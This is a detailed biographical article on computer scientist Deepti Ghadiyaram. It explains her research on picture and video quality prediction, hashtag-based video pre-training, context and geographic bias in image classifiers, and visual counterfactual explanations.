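# Deepti Ghadiyaram's research career, from image quality to interpretability

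## Who is Deepti Ghadiyaram, and with whom has she worked?

Deepti Ghadiyaram is a computer scientist who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and videos, and more recently on models that generate them. She has been an assistant professor of computer science at Boston University (BU) since July 2024, with affiliations in electrical and computer engineering and in computing and data sciences. Before that, she spent five years as a research scientist at Meta AI and then worked at Runway, a company that makes video-generation software. Her doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin was about predicting how good pictures and videos look to people. Much of her group's work at BU concerns interpretability, the attempt to find out what happens inside a model when it produces an output.

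In autumn 2025 BU named her a Moorman-Simon Interdisciplinary Career Development Professor, a title she holds until 2028. The title comes with a non-renewable three-year research award and covers part of her salary. BU's provost wrote in *2025-2026 Career Development Professorship Awardees* (Waters, 2025) that it goes to faculty who do "truly interdisciplinary work" and who hold, or could hold, appointments in several of BU's schools. The other two recipients that year were a linguist who also works in computer science and a scholar of communication law.

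Since 2 September 2026 she has also co-directed the Artificial Intelligence Research Initiative (AIR) at BU's Hariri Institute for Computing. Kumar (2026), in *Deepti Ghadiyaram co-leads AI research at Boston University*, reported the appointment from a university release. She shares the post with Kate Saenko, the computer science professor who founded AIR. An earlier co-director, Margrit Betke, died during the year covered by the Hariri Institute's 2025 annual report.

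AIR has more than 20 core and affiliated faculty. Boston University says the group mainly researches models aimed at general artificial intelligence, meaning agents whose skills and capacity to learn approach a person's. Doctoral students and guests present their work at AIR's weekly meetings. Ghadiyaram had been a core member since the summer of 2024. In her new job, she mostly brings people together through seminars and social events, but she also joins the committee that advises on the direction of the whole institute. Saenko told the university that Ghadiyaram's work on vision gives her "unique connections to many of AIR members' research".

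### From Hyderabad to Boston

The dates below come from the CV that Ghadiyaram posted in 2026.

| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 – May 2009 | International Institute of Information Technology, Hyderabad | Bachelor's degree in computer science |
| August 2011 – August 2017 | University of Texas at Austin | Doctorate in computer science |
| October 2017 – January 2023 | Meta AI | Senior research scientist and technical lead |
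| May 2023 – October 2025 | Runway | Member of technical staff |
| July 2024 – present | Boston University | Assistant professor |

Ghadiyaram had never programmed before she started at IIIT-Hyderabad. In an alumni profile the institute published in 2026, she recalls C. V. Jawahar's programming course as a hurdle that kept her in the computer labs for countless hours. She traces her interest in visual media to Jayanthi Sivaswamy's course on image processing and P. J. Narayanan's on computer graphics. She was drawn to research when she found that she could "take an image, program an algorithm, and transform it into something else". In her third year, she and a friend had their first paper accepted at an Indian computer vision conference.

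Ghadiyaram spent part of the gap between 2009 and 2011 working on Samvedana, a charity she had founded towards the end of her degree. It raised money for students and smaller charities from companies and from friends in well-paid jobs. She found it very hard to make the charity support itself financially, and after about eighteen months she went back to research. She went to Austin for a master's degree, unsure whether she could manage a doctorate, and stayed because her adviser offered her a doctoral place based on her work in his group.

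The last two jobs in the table overlap. Ghadiyaram's CV shows that she worked at both Runway and Boston University from July 2024 until she left Runway in October 2025. Kumar wrongly implies that she left Runway when she started at BU. The university's computer science department page and *Deepti Ghadiyaram*, a profile on its data sciences faculty's site, still list her on Runway's staff. The profile describes her work there as improving the quality and safety of generative models.

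IIIT-Hyderabad credits her with more than 50 publications and two co-authored books, and gave her its distinguished alumni award in 2021. Since January 2026 she has had an award from the Deep Partnership programme of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US scheme that gives researchers access to computing power and data. She has also helped run conferences. In 2022 she was a programme chair for the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2025 and 2026 she was a chair for broadening participation at CVPR, the largest computer vision conference. In 2025 that job involved finding and supporting students who could not afford to attend.

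### Advisers, colleagues and students

Alan Bovik, who works on the perceived quality of images and video, supervised Ghadiyaram's doctorate at Austin. A longer CV from July 2025 lists Zhenqiang Ying, Haoran Niu and Maniratnam Mandal as her collaborators there from 2018 to 2021, when she was already at Meta. So she kept working on picture quality after taking a job in image and video recognition.

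The same CV lists three interns she supervised at Meta: Zhenheng Yang in 2018, Krishna Kumar Singh in 2019 and Simon Vandenhende in 2021. Dhruv Mahajan, a colleague there, co-wrote several papers with her. In 2021 and 2022 she also worked with Vikram Ramaswamy, Sing Yu Lin and Dora Zhao at Princeton, where Olga Russakovsky leads a group that studies computer vision and its social biases.

Ghadiyaram's first doctoral students at BU were Dahye Kim and Tianle Chen. Her CV lists both as starting in autumn 2025, but Kim's own CV lists September 2024, straight after a master's degree at Yonsei University in Seoul, and Kim is more likely to have her own starting date right. Kim's interests include image and video synthesis, interpretability and safety. In September 2026 the Hariri Institute gave community recognition awards to both Kim and Ghadiyaram. Chen works on the reliability and interpretability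 of multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of input, such as images and text. The Hariri Institute made him one of its five graduate student fellows for 2026, a three-year appointment.

Ghadiyaram lists three more doctoral students as starting in autumn 2026: Xavier Thomas, Youngsun Lim and Manushree Vasu. She recorded these plans more than a year ahead. Thomas and Lim were both publishing with her by the end of 2025, so for them the date marks at most a change of status. Thomas had come to BU by way of the Manipal Institute of Technology in India, the social media company ShareChat, and projects with groups at Brown University and the MIT Media Lab. His CV also includes an earlier preprint written with Mahajan, which links him to Ghadiyaram's Meta years.

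Three master's students, Chaitanya Chakka, Satya Galla and Ketan Saichandran, joined in spring 2025. Saichandran and Thomas wrote a paper with Prakhar Kaushik and Ghadiyaram on making image generators follow written prompts more closely by supplying the details in stages. They presented it at a CVPR workshop that year.

### Four terms

In January 2025, Ghadiyaram listed representation learning and explainable AI among her research interests. By July, her CV listed generative modelling and interpretable machine learning instead. Readers need four ideas to understand these terms and her related work.

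A neural network does arithmetic in a series of layers. The first layer receives an image as a grid of pixel values, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. Each list is a **representation** of the image, and researchers also call its numbers **features**. Representations are useful because training tends to give similar lists to images that are alike in ways that matter for the task. Two photographs of a dog, one in snow and one on a sofa, have very different pixels but may have similar representations, so a very simple program can learn to separate dogs from cats using the lists.

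**Pre-training** means training a model on a large, general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. A network trained on millions of photographs has learned to recognise edges, textures and common objects, so it usually needs far fewer labelled examples of, say, surgical instruments than a network trained from scratch.

A **diffusion model** generates images or videos by removing noise. During training, the developers take a real picture and blend it with random noise. In symbols, the noisy picture at timestep *t* is

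x_t = a_t · x_0 + b_t · ε

where x_0 is the original picture, ε is the noise, and the weights a_t and b_t set the blend. As *t* rises, a_t shrinks and b_t grows, until almost nothing of the picture remains. The network receives x_t and *t*, usually with a text description, and has to estimate the noise. Training adjusts it to make the estimate more accurate. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise at the highest timestep, removes a little of the noise it estimates, and repeats this down to zero. High timesteps therefore come first in generation, and the picture emerges as the numbers fall. Video models do the same with many frames at once.

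An image-generating model learns how to turn a prompt into a picture during training, and what it learns is spread over millions or billions of numbers rather than written as rules by a person. **Interpretability** is research into what a model's internal computations represent and how they produce its outputs. In *Revelio*, for example, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) studied what kind of visual information the representations inside diffusion models carry.

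### The group's work outside interpretability

Ghadiyaram told IIIT-Hyderabad that when software runs in robots or other serious applications, "we should fully understand the errors that models can make". Some of her group's work studies those errors by measuring what a model produces.

A generated clip of a person doing a cartwheel can look fine in every frame and still be wrong, because the limbs move in ways that no body could. In *Generative Action Tell-Tales*, Thomas, Lim and colleagues (2025) worked on an automatic score for human motion in generated clips. They checked it against people's ratings with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when the order is identical. To see which information the score depended on, they set each type of input to zero in turn, retrained the model from scratch each time and measured the agreement again. Agreement fell most when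 they removed motion, by which they mean the rate at which all the other inputs change over time. This fits the cartwheel example, since a measure that looked only at individual frames would miss much of what people object to.

Swift Sampling, a method from May 2026, deals with videos that already exist. A model that answers questions about an hour-long recording cannot usually take in every frame, so something has to choose. The common default is to take frames at regular intervals, which wastes many of them on stretches where nothing happens. Swift Sampling looks for surprises instead. It treats the video as a path through the space of representations, with one point for each frame, and works out how fast the features are changing (their velocity) and how that speed is itself changing (their acceleration). A Taylor expansion, the standard way to extend a curve from its local behaviour,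 then predicts where the path should go next. With terms up to acceleration it reads

z(t + h) ≈ z(t) + h · v(t) + ½ h² · a(t)

where z(t) is the representation at time *t*, *h* is the step forward, and v and a are the velocity and acceleration. The method keeps the frames that land furthest from the prediction. In a long shot of an empty corridor the prediction holds and the frames add little; when somebody opens a door, it fails, and those frames go to the model.

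The method needs no training and adds about 2% to the baseline's computation, roughly a thirtieth of what leading alternatives add. On three benchmarks of questions about long videos, it outperformed regular sampling and earlier methods that also choose frames without looking at the question. The largest gain was 12.5 percentage points, and the method helps most when the video is long and the model is limited to a few frames. Ignoring the question reduces computation but could, in principle, cause the method to miss relevant frames. If someone asks about the colour of a wall that never changes, for example, surprise doesn't help find the right frame. Swift Sampling reduces the computation a model needs to understand videos, though Kumar, who lists it among Ghadiyaram's recent research, mistakenly describes it as a way to reduce the computation needed to generate them.

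The group also has two applied projects that are further from its usual research. One is an AI assistant for paediatric emergencies, which Ghadiyaram is developing with an emergency doctor. According to IIIT-Hyderabad, the aim is to produce trauma-care protocols that first responders can apply immediately, before an injured child reaches hospital.

The other concerns sign language, and accounts of it differ. Barlow (2025), in *Boston University Names Seven Junior Faculty Career Development Professors*, quotes George Kollios, who chairs her department and nominated her for the professorship, calling it one of her "hallmark projects". Kollios described its goal as recognising sign languages for which little data exists. Waters also wrote of sign language recognition, with collaborators on BU's main and medical campuses. The IIIT-Hyderabad profile instead describes a digital assistant that translates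 a teacher's speech in real time so that deaf pupils can follow the lesson. Recognition turns signing into text, whereas such an assistant has to start from speech. A classroom in which deaf and hearing people talk to each other would need both, so the accounts may describe two halves of one plan. They all give the project's aims, but none reports how well a system works.

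## How did she teach computers to judge picture quality?

Ghadiyaram's doctoral research with Bovik was on software that predicts how good a photograph looks to people. Such programs already existed and did well in tests, but they had learned from artificial examples. Database builders took a few clean photographs and added a single defect, such as blur, noise or JPEG compression, to each copy. One standard collection, the LIVE database, contained 779 of these copies, made from only 29 pictures. But a photograph taken on a phone in a dim room may be dark, grainy and blurred at once, and compressing a grainy picture can create marks that neither defect would produce alone.

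A phone or a social network has no perfect version of a user's picture to compare it with, so it has to predict quality from the picture alone. This is called no-reference quality assessment. The value to predict is usually the mean opinion score, the average of many viewers' ratings. If three viewers give a picture 40, 55 and 70 out of 100, its mean opinion score is 55. Researchers test a predictor on pictures it has not seen, usually by measuring the Spearman correlation between its scores and the viewers'. On the LIVE pictures, several predictors reached a correlation of 0.94 or more.

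### A database of ordinary photographs

To test these programs on real photographs, Ghadiyaram and Bovik (2015) built the LIVE In the Wild Image Quality Challenge Database, which they describe in *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality*. It holds 1,162 pictures taken on phones and tablets. Photographers at the University of Texas and Yonsei University helped collect them, and the researchers added no defects. Ghadiyaram had presented early results at a signal-processing conference in November 2014, where she was a finalist for the best-paper prize.

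The ratings came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker practised on 7 pictures and then rated 43 more using a slider that ran from "bad" to "excellent". The software converted each slider position to a number from 1 to 100. The job typically took a little over four minutes and paid 30 cents.

Ghadiyaram and Bovik had no control over the workers' screens, lighting or attention, so they needed ways to catch careless raters. They admitted only workers with a good record on the site, and each could take part only once. Five pictures in every batch appeared twice, and the researchers excluded any worker whose two ratings differed by more than 20 points on at least three of the five. They also excluded anyone who needed glasses but had rated the pictures without them. They rejected 134 people and kept more than 350,000 ratings from over 8,100 others,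 about 175 for each picture.

*BIQ2021* (2022), which introduces a later database, criticises the collection as small and limited in content, and says that crowdsourcing saved time but made the ratings less reliable. The criticism about size is fair, as Ghadiyaram's later work showed, but the one about reliability is weaker. When she and Bovik randomly split the raters into two halves, the two sets of average scores correlated at 0.99. They also included five pictures that other viewers had already rated in a laboratory, and the crowd's scores correlated with the laboratory's at 0.985, though five pictures is a small sample.

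In a separate study, they asked people to name the main defect in each photograph. Viewers agreed about some pictures, split evenly between two answers on others, and split three ways on the hardest ones. That was a problem for two existing predictors, DIIVINE and C-DIIVINE, which first identify which of five standard defects a picture has. The researchers had to skip that step to test them on the new photographs.

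### How FRIQUEE works

Ghadiyaram's predictor is FRIQUEE, short for Feature maps based Referenceless Image Quality Evaluation Engine. She and Bovik based it on natural scene statistics, the numerical regularities that good photographs share regardless of subject (Ghadiyaram and Bovik, 2016, *Perceptual Quality Prediction on Authentically Distorted Images Using a Bag of Features*).

The program first separates the picture into brightness and several kinds of colour information. One of its colour spaces imitates the three types of cone cell in the human eye. It then normalises most of the resulting maps, so that each pixel's value is relative to its surroundings. For brightness the formula is

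N(i, j) = (L(i, j) − μ(i, j)) / (σ(i, j) + 1)

where L is the brightness of the pixel at row *i* and column *j*, μ is a weighted average over the 7-by-7 block of pixels around it, and σ is the standard deviation within that block, a measure of local contrast. Adding 1 avoids division by zero in flat areas such as a clear sky.

In a good photograph, a histogram of these values comes close to a bell curve. FRIQUEE measures departures from that shape by fitting a more flexible family of curves,

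f(x) ∝ exp(−(|x| / β)^α)

where β sets the width and α the shape, and α = 2 gives the ordinary bell curve. One clean photograph in the LIVE collection has an α of 2.09. Compressing it lowers α to 1.12, and adding noise to it instead raises α to 3.02. Earlier predictors relied on shifts like these. But a blurred, noisy picture from the new database has an α of 2.12, almost the same as the clean one, so this measurement alone would let a bad photograph pass as a good one.

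FRIQUEE therefore takes 564 measurements. It uses the colour maps, the products of neighbouring pixels, and the map of σ itself, which earlier predictors computed but made little use of. The blurred picture with the clean-looking brightness curve stands out in a map of its yellow content. Support vector regression, a standard learning method, then uses rated photographs to find a function that predicts a picture's mean opinion score from the 564 numbers.

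The table gives Spearman correlations between human ratings and the scores from FRIQUEE and four competing methods. The last two columns show medians over 50 random sets of test photographs.

| Predictor | Trained and tested on LIVE | Trained on LIVE, tested on real photographs | Trained and tested on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRIQUEE | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| C-DIIVINE | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
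| BRISQUE | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| DIIVINE | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| BLIINDS-II | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

The middle column is the best evidence for FRIQUEE. When trained only on artificial defects, it ranked real photographs nearly as well as when trained on real ones, while BRISQUE lost more than half its score. In the last column, FRIQUEE's lead over C-DIIVINE is only 0.03, less than the typical variation between test sets. A statistical test favoured FRIQUEE, but the 50 test sets share many pictures, which makes the result look more certain than it is. FRIQUEE also takes 328 of its 564 measurements from C-DIIVINE, applying them to brightness and three colour maps. Brightness measurements alone gave FRIQUEE a correlation of 0.61, so the colour information added about 0.05.

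Other researchers adopted the argument for using many different measurements. *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment with Global Statistical Features* cites that argument as the reason for its predictor, which uses its own set of 132 measurements.

### From whole pictures to patches

Ghadiyaram and Bovik had judged their database too small to justify deep learning, in which a network with many layers learns its own measurements. After she moved to Meta, she and Bovik's group collected much more data. *From Patches to Pictures (PaQ-2-PiQ)* (Ying, Niu and colleagues, 2020) covered photographs, and *Patch-VQ* (Ying, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) covered videos. The last paper in the series, *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (Ying, Ghadiyaram and Bovik, 2022), covered video calls and added sound.

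| Study | Whole pictures or videos | Patches rated | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE In the Wild | 1,162 pictures | none | over 8,100 | over 350,000 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 39,810 pictures | 119,430 | 7,865 | 3.9 million |
| Patch-VQ | 38,811 videos | 116,433 | 6,284 | 5.5 million |
| Telepresence | 2,320 videos | none | 526 | 78,880 |

For PaQ-2-PiQ, the team chose pictures from public collections so that their brightness, colourfulness, number of faces and other properties matched those of 15 million random Facebook uploads. They cut three patches from each picture, with sides 40%, 30% and 20% as long as the original's, and had people rate these separately. Most raters saw only patches or only whole pictures.

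Ying and colleagues then compared three versions of a neural network that had already learned to recognise objects. The version trained only on whole pictures reached a Spearman correlation of 0.571 on the test photographs. Training on the patch ratings as well raised this only to 0.576. The final version, which also used its patch predictions to help judge the whole picture, reached 0.601. The gain was much larger on the smallest patches, from 0.633 for the whole-picture network to 0.786 for the final version. The patch ratings therefore helped the network mainly to judge parts of a picture, and it could then map which areas of a photograph were blurred or badly exposed.

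These correlations are lower than FRIQUEE's, but the pictures were harder to rank. Most photographs on social media are reasonably good, so their scores lie close together, and the average scores from two random halves of the raters correlated at only 0.48. The whole-picture network reached 0.844 when the team retrained it on LIVE In the Wild, compared with FRIQUEE's 0.66. It used no patch ratings, which suggests that most of the progress since FRIQUEE came from deep learning itself.

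Video adds defects that come and go, such as a dropped frame or a brief loss of focus. For Patch-VQ, the team therefore cut patches in three ways: part of the frame for the whole clip, the full frame for part of the clip, or part of the frame for part of the clip. According to the paper's supplementary material, a person needs 15 to 20 seconds to rate a clip, so the team limited itself to one size of each kind.

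Patch-VQ uses one network, taken from PaQ-2-PiQ, for single frames and another for short runs of frames. A third network tracks how their outputs change over time and predicts a score. Training with patches raised the correlation between its scores and viewers' ratings from 0.814 to 0.827 on the main test set, and from 0.686 to 0.711 on high-resolution videos. As with photographs, patches made a bigger difference to local judgements than to overall scores. Ying and colleagues give the example of a clip of a dog, blurred by its own movement, beside an underexposed desk. The quality map from the version trained with patches shows both faults, while the other version's map shows neither.

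Other researchers soon did better on whole videos. *Analysis of Video Quality Datasets via Design of Minimalistic Video Quality Models* (2023) lists scores of 0.827 for *Patch-VQ*, 0.876 for a newer model, FAST-VQA, and 0.833 for its own deliberately simple model, built on a standard image network. The datasets and methods have remained in use, however. By July 2026, PaQ-2-PiQ had 326 citations and Patch-VQ had 184, according to the University of Colorado's listings.

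The telepresence study, which Meta funded, began during the COVID-19 pandemic's surge in video calls. The researchers took recorded meetings from the Internet Archive and YouTube and had people rate picture and sound together. Their model, Tele-VQA, scores the two separately on a five-point scale and combines them with a formula from earlier research:

S = 1.12 + 0.007 · A + 0.24 · V + 0.088 · A · V

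where A is the sound score and V the picture score. Because of the last term, sound matters more when the picture is good. Losing one point of sound quality costs about 0.45 points if the picture scores 5, but only about 0.1 if it scores 1.

On these calls, the best existing video model had a correlation of 0.601 with viewers' ratings. Tele-VQA reached 0.633 from the picture alone and 0.663 with sound. Sound alone reached only 0.114, so it was useful only as a supplement. Tele-VQA also scores quality during the call, and if one signal drops out, it keeps using that signal's last available score. Call software could therefore use the results to adjust a connection while people are still talking.

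### What the score leaves out

Every model in this line of work predicts an average. In LIVE In the Wild, individual ratings of a picture typically varied by about 19 points around the mean on the 100-point scale. A score of 50 could mean that everyone found a photograph mediocre, or that half the viewers liked it and half did not. The averages are very stable because each rests on about 175 ratings, but a stable average can still hide disagreement among viewers. *Parameterized Image Quality Score Distribution Prediction* (2022) studied the full spread of opinion. The existing databases gave only mean scores, so 206 people rated the old LIVE pictures again.

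Predicting a rating also doesn't explain it. Viewers gave one video in the Patch-VQ study 75.7, but the model predicted 47.4. The video's background was blurred, and Ying and colleagues think viewers found the blur attractive while the model treated it as a fault. They had less evidence to explain a video-game clip that viewers scored at 21 and the model at 54.7, but they suggest that people expect sharper images from modern games. Both explanations are plausible guesses, made by looking at the clips afterwards. A quality map would show where the model predicted low quality, but not which property of the image lowered the score, or whether people disliked it for the same reason.

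The first example also makes it harder to separate quality from aesthetics, a distinction the research depends on. The PaQ-2-PiQ team treated quality as freedom from visible defects, and aesthetics as including mood and composition. Ghadiyaram and Bovik had also told their raters to ignore aesthetics. If viewers reward attractive blur anyway, the average score reflects both quality and aesthetics.

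### Quality assessment in 2025 and 2026

Recent work often starts from large multimodal models, which can describe a picture as well as score it. *The New Frontier of Quality Evaluation for Visual Sensors* surveys these methods. *Q-Adapt* (2025) trains such a model to assess quality by giving it instructions in stages, while *Q-Hawkeye* (2026) uses policy optimisation, a form of training by reward. Both cite PaQ-2-PiQ. Written descriptions have also become part of the data. *Scaling-up Perceptual Video Quality Assessment* (2025) includes a step that grades descriptions of a video's quality from 0 to 2 and corrects the faulty ones. Unlike a single number, a description can identify a defect, but even a fluent one may not reflect how the model reached its score.

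A paper from September 2026, *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, looks instead for the dimensions behind people's judgements. With two dimensions, its model arranges the pictures in one dataset from large repeating structures, such as corridors, to fine clutter, such as gravel, on one dimension, and from colourful outdoor scenes to muted indoor objects on the other. In another dataset, one dimension is again colour, but the other separates single subjects from repeated elements such as fence posts. These dimensions describe a picture's content more than its flaws, which fits a long-standing finding that the same amount of compression can ruin one photograph and go unnoticed in another.

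## What did she work on at Meta AI and Runway?

At Meta AI, Ghadiyaram continued her quality studies with Bovik, but most of her other published research was on recognition, which means getting software to name the objects and actions in a picture or video. According to IIIT-Hyderabad, she also built algorithms that detect objectionable content on Facebook and Instagram. In her research, she and her colleagues first looked for much larger supplies of training data, then turned to the undesirable patterns that models learn from such data.

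### Learning actions from hashtags

In 2019, public datasets of carefully labelled videos had at most a few hundred thousand clips and fewer than a thousand different labels. Somebody has to watch a video to label it, so making these datasets bigger is expensive. In *Large-scale weakly-supervised pre-training for video action recognition*, Ghadiyaram, Feiszli and colleagues (2019) avoided this cost by using hashtags that people had already put on their own videos as labels. Training on cheap, noisy labels like these is called weak supervision.

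Ghadiyaram and her colleagues started from Kinetics, a standard collection of short clips showing 400 human actions. They generated hashtags for each action, such as #catchfish and #fishcatching for "catching a fish", then downloaded public videos tagged with at least one of them. This gave them more than 65 million videos covering 359 of the actions, but too few videos for the other 41. Nobody checked the labels, so a hashtag could be wrong, and even a correct one didn't show when the action happened in a video that might last a minute.

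The team pre-trained an existing type of video network on this material and then adapted it to smaller, labelled datasets. Without pre-training, one version of the network named the right action in 67.0% of Kinetics test clips. With pre-training on all 65 million videos, it reached 74.8%. Each doubling of the number of videos raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. When the team froze the pre-trained network and trained only a simple classifier on its features, accuracy was 73.0%, so the network had learned most of what the task required from the hashtags alone.

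The researchers also compared different kinds of hashtags, building sets of 19 million videos from nouns, verbs, verb-noun pairs and the Kinetics actions. Pre-training helped most when the hashtags overlapped with the labels in the final task. On Kinetics, hashtags from its own list beat the others by at least 5.5 percentage points. Verb-noun pairs didn't give the best results on a kitchen dataset, even though its labels were also verb-noun pairs, probably because the videos were spread very unevenly over 10,653 pairs, which left many pairs with few examples.

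When the team used five million videos of either length, videos of about a minute beat videos of up to five seconds by 60.6% to 57.4%, presumably because they showed more varied material. When the team fixed the total running time, many short videos beat a few long ones. Four-second cuts from the middle of long videos reached only 51.4%, which suggests that people who post a very short video tend to keep the part with the action.

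The table compares the team's largest network with the best earlier results the team cited. EPIC-Kitchens contains first-person videos of people in their own kitchens, and Something-Something tests whether a network can tell apart actions that differ only slightly.

| Benchmark | Best earlier accuracy | After hashtag pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| Something-Something | 49.5% | 51.6% |
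| EPIC-Kitchens, kitchens absent from training | 21.0% | 25.6% |
| EPIC-Kitchens, kitchens seen in training | 36.7% | 34.5% |

The models in these comparisons differ in design and input, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the hashtags. A more controlled experiment with a small network showed that pre-training on video helped. The network scored 71.7% on Kinetics after pre-training on clips, against 67.5% for the best version pre-trained on still images or single frames.

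An entry based on this work won second place in the 2019 EPIC-Kitchens action recognition challenge. *EPIC-KITCHENS* (Damen, Price and colleagues, 2019) lists it as second in unfamiliar kitchens and third in familiar ones. One of the entries above it in familiar kitchens was ineligible for a prize because its team included challenge organisers, who had had the data for longer. Within a year, five more teams had beaten the second-ranked method of 2019, according to *EPIC KITCHENS Challenges 2020 Report* (2020).

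Meta did not release the videos or the exact hashtags, so other groups couldn't repeat the pre-training, but they could still benefit from it. *FBK-HUPBA Submission to the EPIC-Kitchens Action Recognition 2020 Challenge* (2020) lists a network pre-trained on the 65 million videos among the models that a rival team combined. Since then, video pre-training has come to depend less on labels. Many newer models, including Meta's V-JEPA series, learn by predicting hidden parts of a video, and others learn from videos paired with written descriptions.

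Ghadiyaram also helped make two video datasets. *How2Sign* (Duarte, Palaskar and colleagues, 2020) introduced more than 80 hours of American Sign Language video with matching speech and English transcripts. *Continuous Bangla Sign Language Translation* (2025) still describes the dataset as a valuable resource. *Generic Event Boundary Detection* (Shou, Lei and colleagues, 2021) set the task of finding where one event in a video ends and the next begins, without a fixed list of event types. *Worth Remembering* (2026) uses the benchmark from that paper to test a memory system for robots.

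### Skis without a skier

In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) studied how to prevent classifiers from relying too heavily on what usually appears alongside an object. In the training photographs of COCO-Stuff, a large and widely used collection, skis appear with a person 2,209 times and without one only 29 times. A classifier can therefore do well by treating the person as evidence of skis, but then miss a pair of skis leaning against a wall.

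To find the worst cases, they trained an ordinary classifier and calculated

bias(b, z) = P(b, with z) / P(b, without z)

where *b* is an object such as skis and *z* is a possible companion such as a person. Each P is the average probability that the classifier gives to *b*, taken over pictures that do contain *b*. A ratio of 3 would mean that the classifier is three times as confident about skis when a person is in the picture. The team then worked on the 20 most biased pairs.

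Context is often useful, so they didn't want to remove it altogether. Their method splits the classifier's final representation at random into two halves, x_o and x_s, and adds up the evidence from each:

score = W_o · x_o + W_s · x_s

The two W terms are weights that the network learns. When a training picture shows skis without a person, the method replaces x_s with its recent average and leaves W_s unchanged. Only the first half can learn from that picture, so it has to learn what skis themselves look like. When skis and a person appear together, both halves learn as usual. The method also counts the rare pictures of skis alone more heavily during training. After training, the classifier uses both halves for every picture and takes no longer than before.

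The table shows mean average precision for the 20 biased objects. This score, out of 100, is higher when a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't.

| Training method | Object without its companion | Object with its companion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Discarding pictures that show both | 28.4 | 28.7 |
| Giving ten times the weight to the object alone | 30.4 | 60.8 |
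| Splitting the representation | 28.8 | 66.0 |

Giving more weight to the rare pictures produced the largest gain in the first column but lowered the score in the second by more than five points. Splitting the representation hardly lowered the second score. On 60 other objects without a strong bias, the average score fell by about 0.2 points.

The improvement for individual objects is less certain. The score for skis without a person rose by 24.2 points, but Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, counted only nine such pictures in the test set. Average precision also tends to be lower when the target is rare, so the gap between the two columns overstates how much the classifier depends on accompanying objects.

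Kim, Zhang and two others at Princeton spent about four months rebuilding the method with advice from the original team but without its code. They confirmed the main finding on three of the four datasets, where splitting the representation helped with out-of-context objects. On the fourth, which covers attributes of animals, splitting made results worse.

Singh and colleagues also mapped the image regions that each half of the representation relied on. For a picture of a car, the first half relied on the car and the second on the road. An earlier version of their method used such maps in training to penalise the classifier when its regions for an object and its companion overlapped. That version gained less on objects alone (26.4) and lost more on objects with their companions (64.9), perhaps because it kept the classifier from using helpful context.

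### Photographs from six regions

Collections of web photographs also have a geographical bias, since most of the pictures come from North America and Western Europe. Ghadiyaram worked with Russakovsky's group at Princeton to build *GeoDE*, a dataset of new photographs. The team worked with Appen, a company that recruits people for data work, to pay more than 4,500 people in Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia for the photographs (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023).

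Each person received the name of an object and took up to three photographs, each of a different example. The object had to be clearly visible and fill at least a quarter of the frame. The dataset has 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, in roughly equal numbers from each region. The researchers own the copyright and had the photographers' permission to use the pictures for machine learning. At $1.08 a picture, the collection cost about $67,000, not counting the researchers' time. This expense is why the dataset is so much smaller than those taken from the web.

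Even the instructions could introduce bias. Too few people sent in pictures of stoves until the team explained that the word meant any cooking surface, whether electric, gas or induction.

The team tested CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions. It recognised 85.8% of the pictures from Europe and 78.7% of those from Africa. A classifier trained on ImageNet, an older web collection, had a similar gap. The differences were much larger for some objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and over 88% of fences in Europe but about 60% in Africa and Southeast Asia. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one region was further from the average than chance would normally explain.

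Most of each region's pictures came from three or four countries, so "Africa" here mainly means Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. Accuracy may be even lower in places where Appen had few workers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then replaced most of a set of ImageNet training pictures with GeoDE ones, keeping the total the same. Accuracy on GeoDE's test pictures rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, but that overstates the dataset's benefit, because the training and test pictures now came from the same source. A simple classifier could tell GeoDE pictures from web pictures 96% of the time, so GeoDE has a recognisable style that a model can learn. DollarStreet, a separate collection of household photographs from many countries, is a fairer test, and average accuracy on it rose from 60% to 69%.

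### Which parts would change the answer?

GeoDE shows where a classifier fails, but not what in the picture led to its answer. Ghadiyaram had worked on that problem a year earlier with Vandenhende, her former intern. One way to explain a decision is to find the smallest change that would reverse it. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Making Heads or Tails*. If a classifier labels a bird a sacred kingfisher, their method looks for the regions that would have to be replaced with regions from pictures of another species for the classifier to answer "stork-billed kingfisher". They call the result a visual counterfactual.

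The method works on the classifier's features rather than on pixels. It divides each picture into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of features for each cell. There are 49 × 49 = 2,401 ways to replace one cell in the first picture with one from the second. An earlier method tried them all, kept the swap that most increased the probability of the other species, and repeated this until the classifier's answer changed.

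That can produce useless explanations. Putting a head where a wing was may change the classifier's answer, but it doesn't tell a person how the wings or heads of the two species differ. The team therefore chose the swap that maximised

log p + 0.4 · log s

where *p* is the probability of the other species after the swap and *s* estimates how likely the two cells are to show the same body part. The estimate comes from a separate network that had learned without any labels. The bird classifier's own features worked poorly for this, because the classifier had learned to tell one kind of beak from another, whereas the task was to recognise that both were beaks.

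The team also let the program choose cells from several pictures of the other species. This made the search almost ten times slower, until they used the body-part estimate to discard 90% of the possible swaps in advance. On a standard set of bird photographs, the share of swaps between cells with the same labelled body part rose from 8.3% to 35.3%, and the average number of swaps needed to change the answer fell from 5.5 to 3.9. Most swaps still failed the matching test, partly because some of the chosen cells contained no labelled part.

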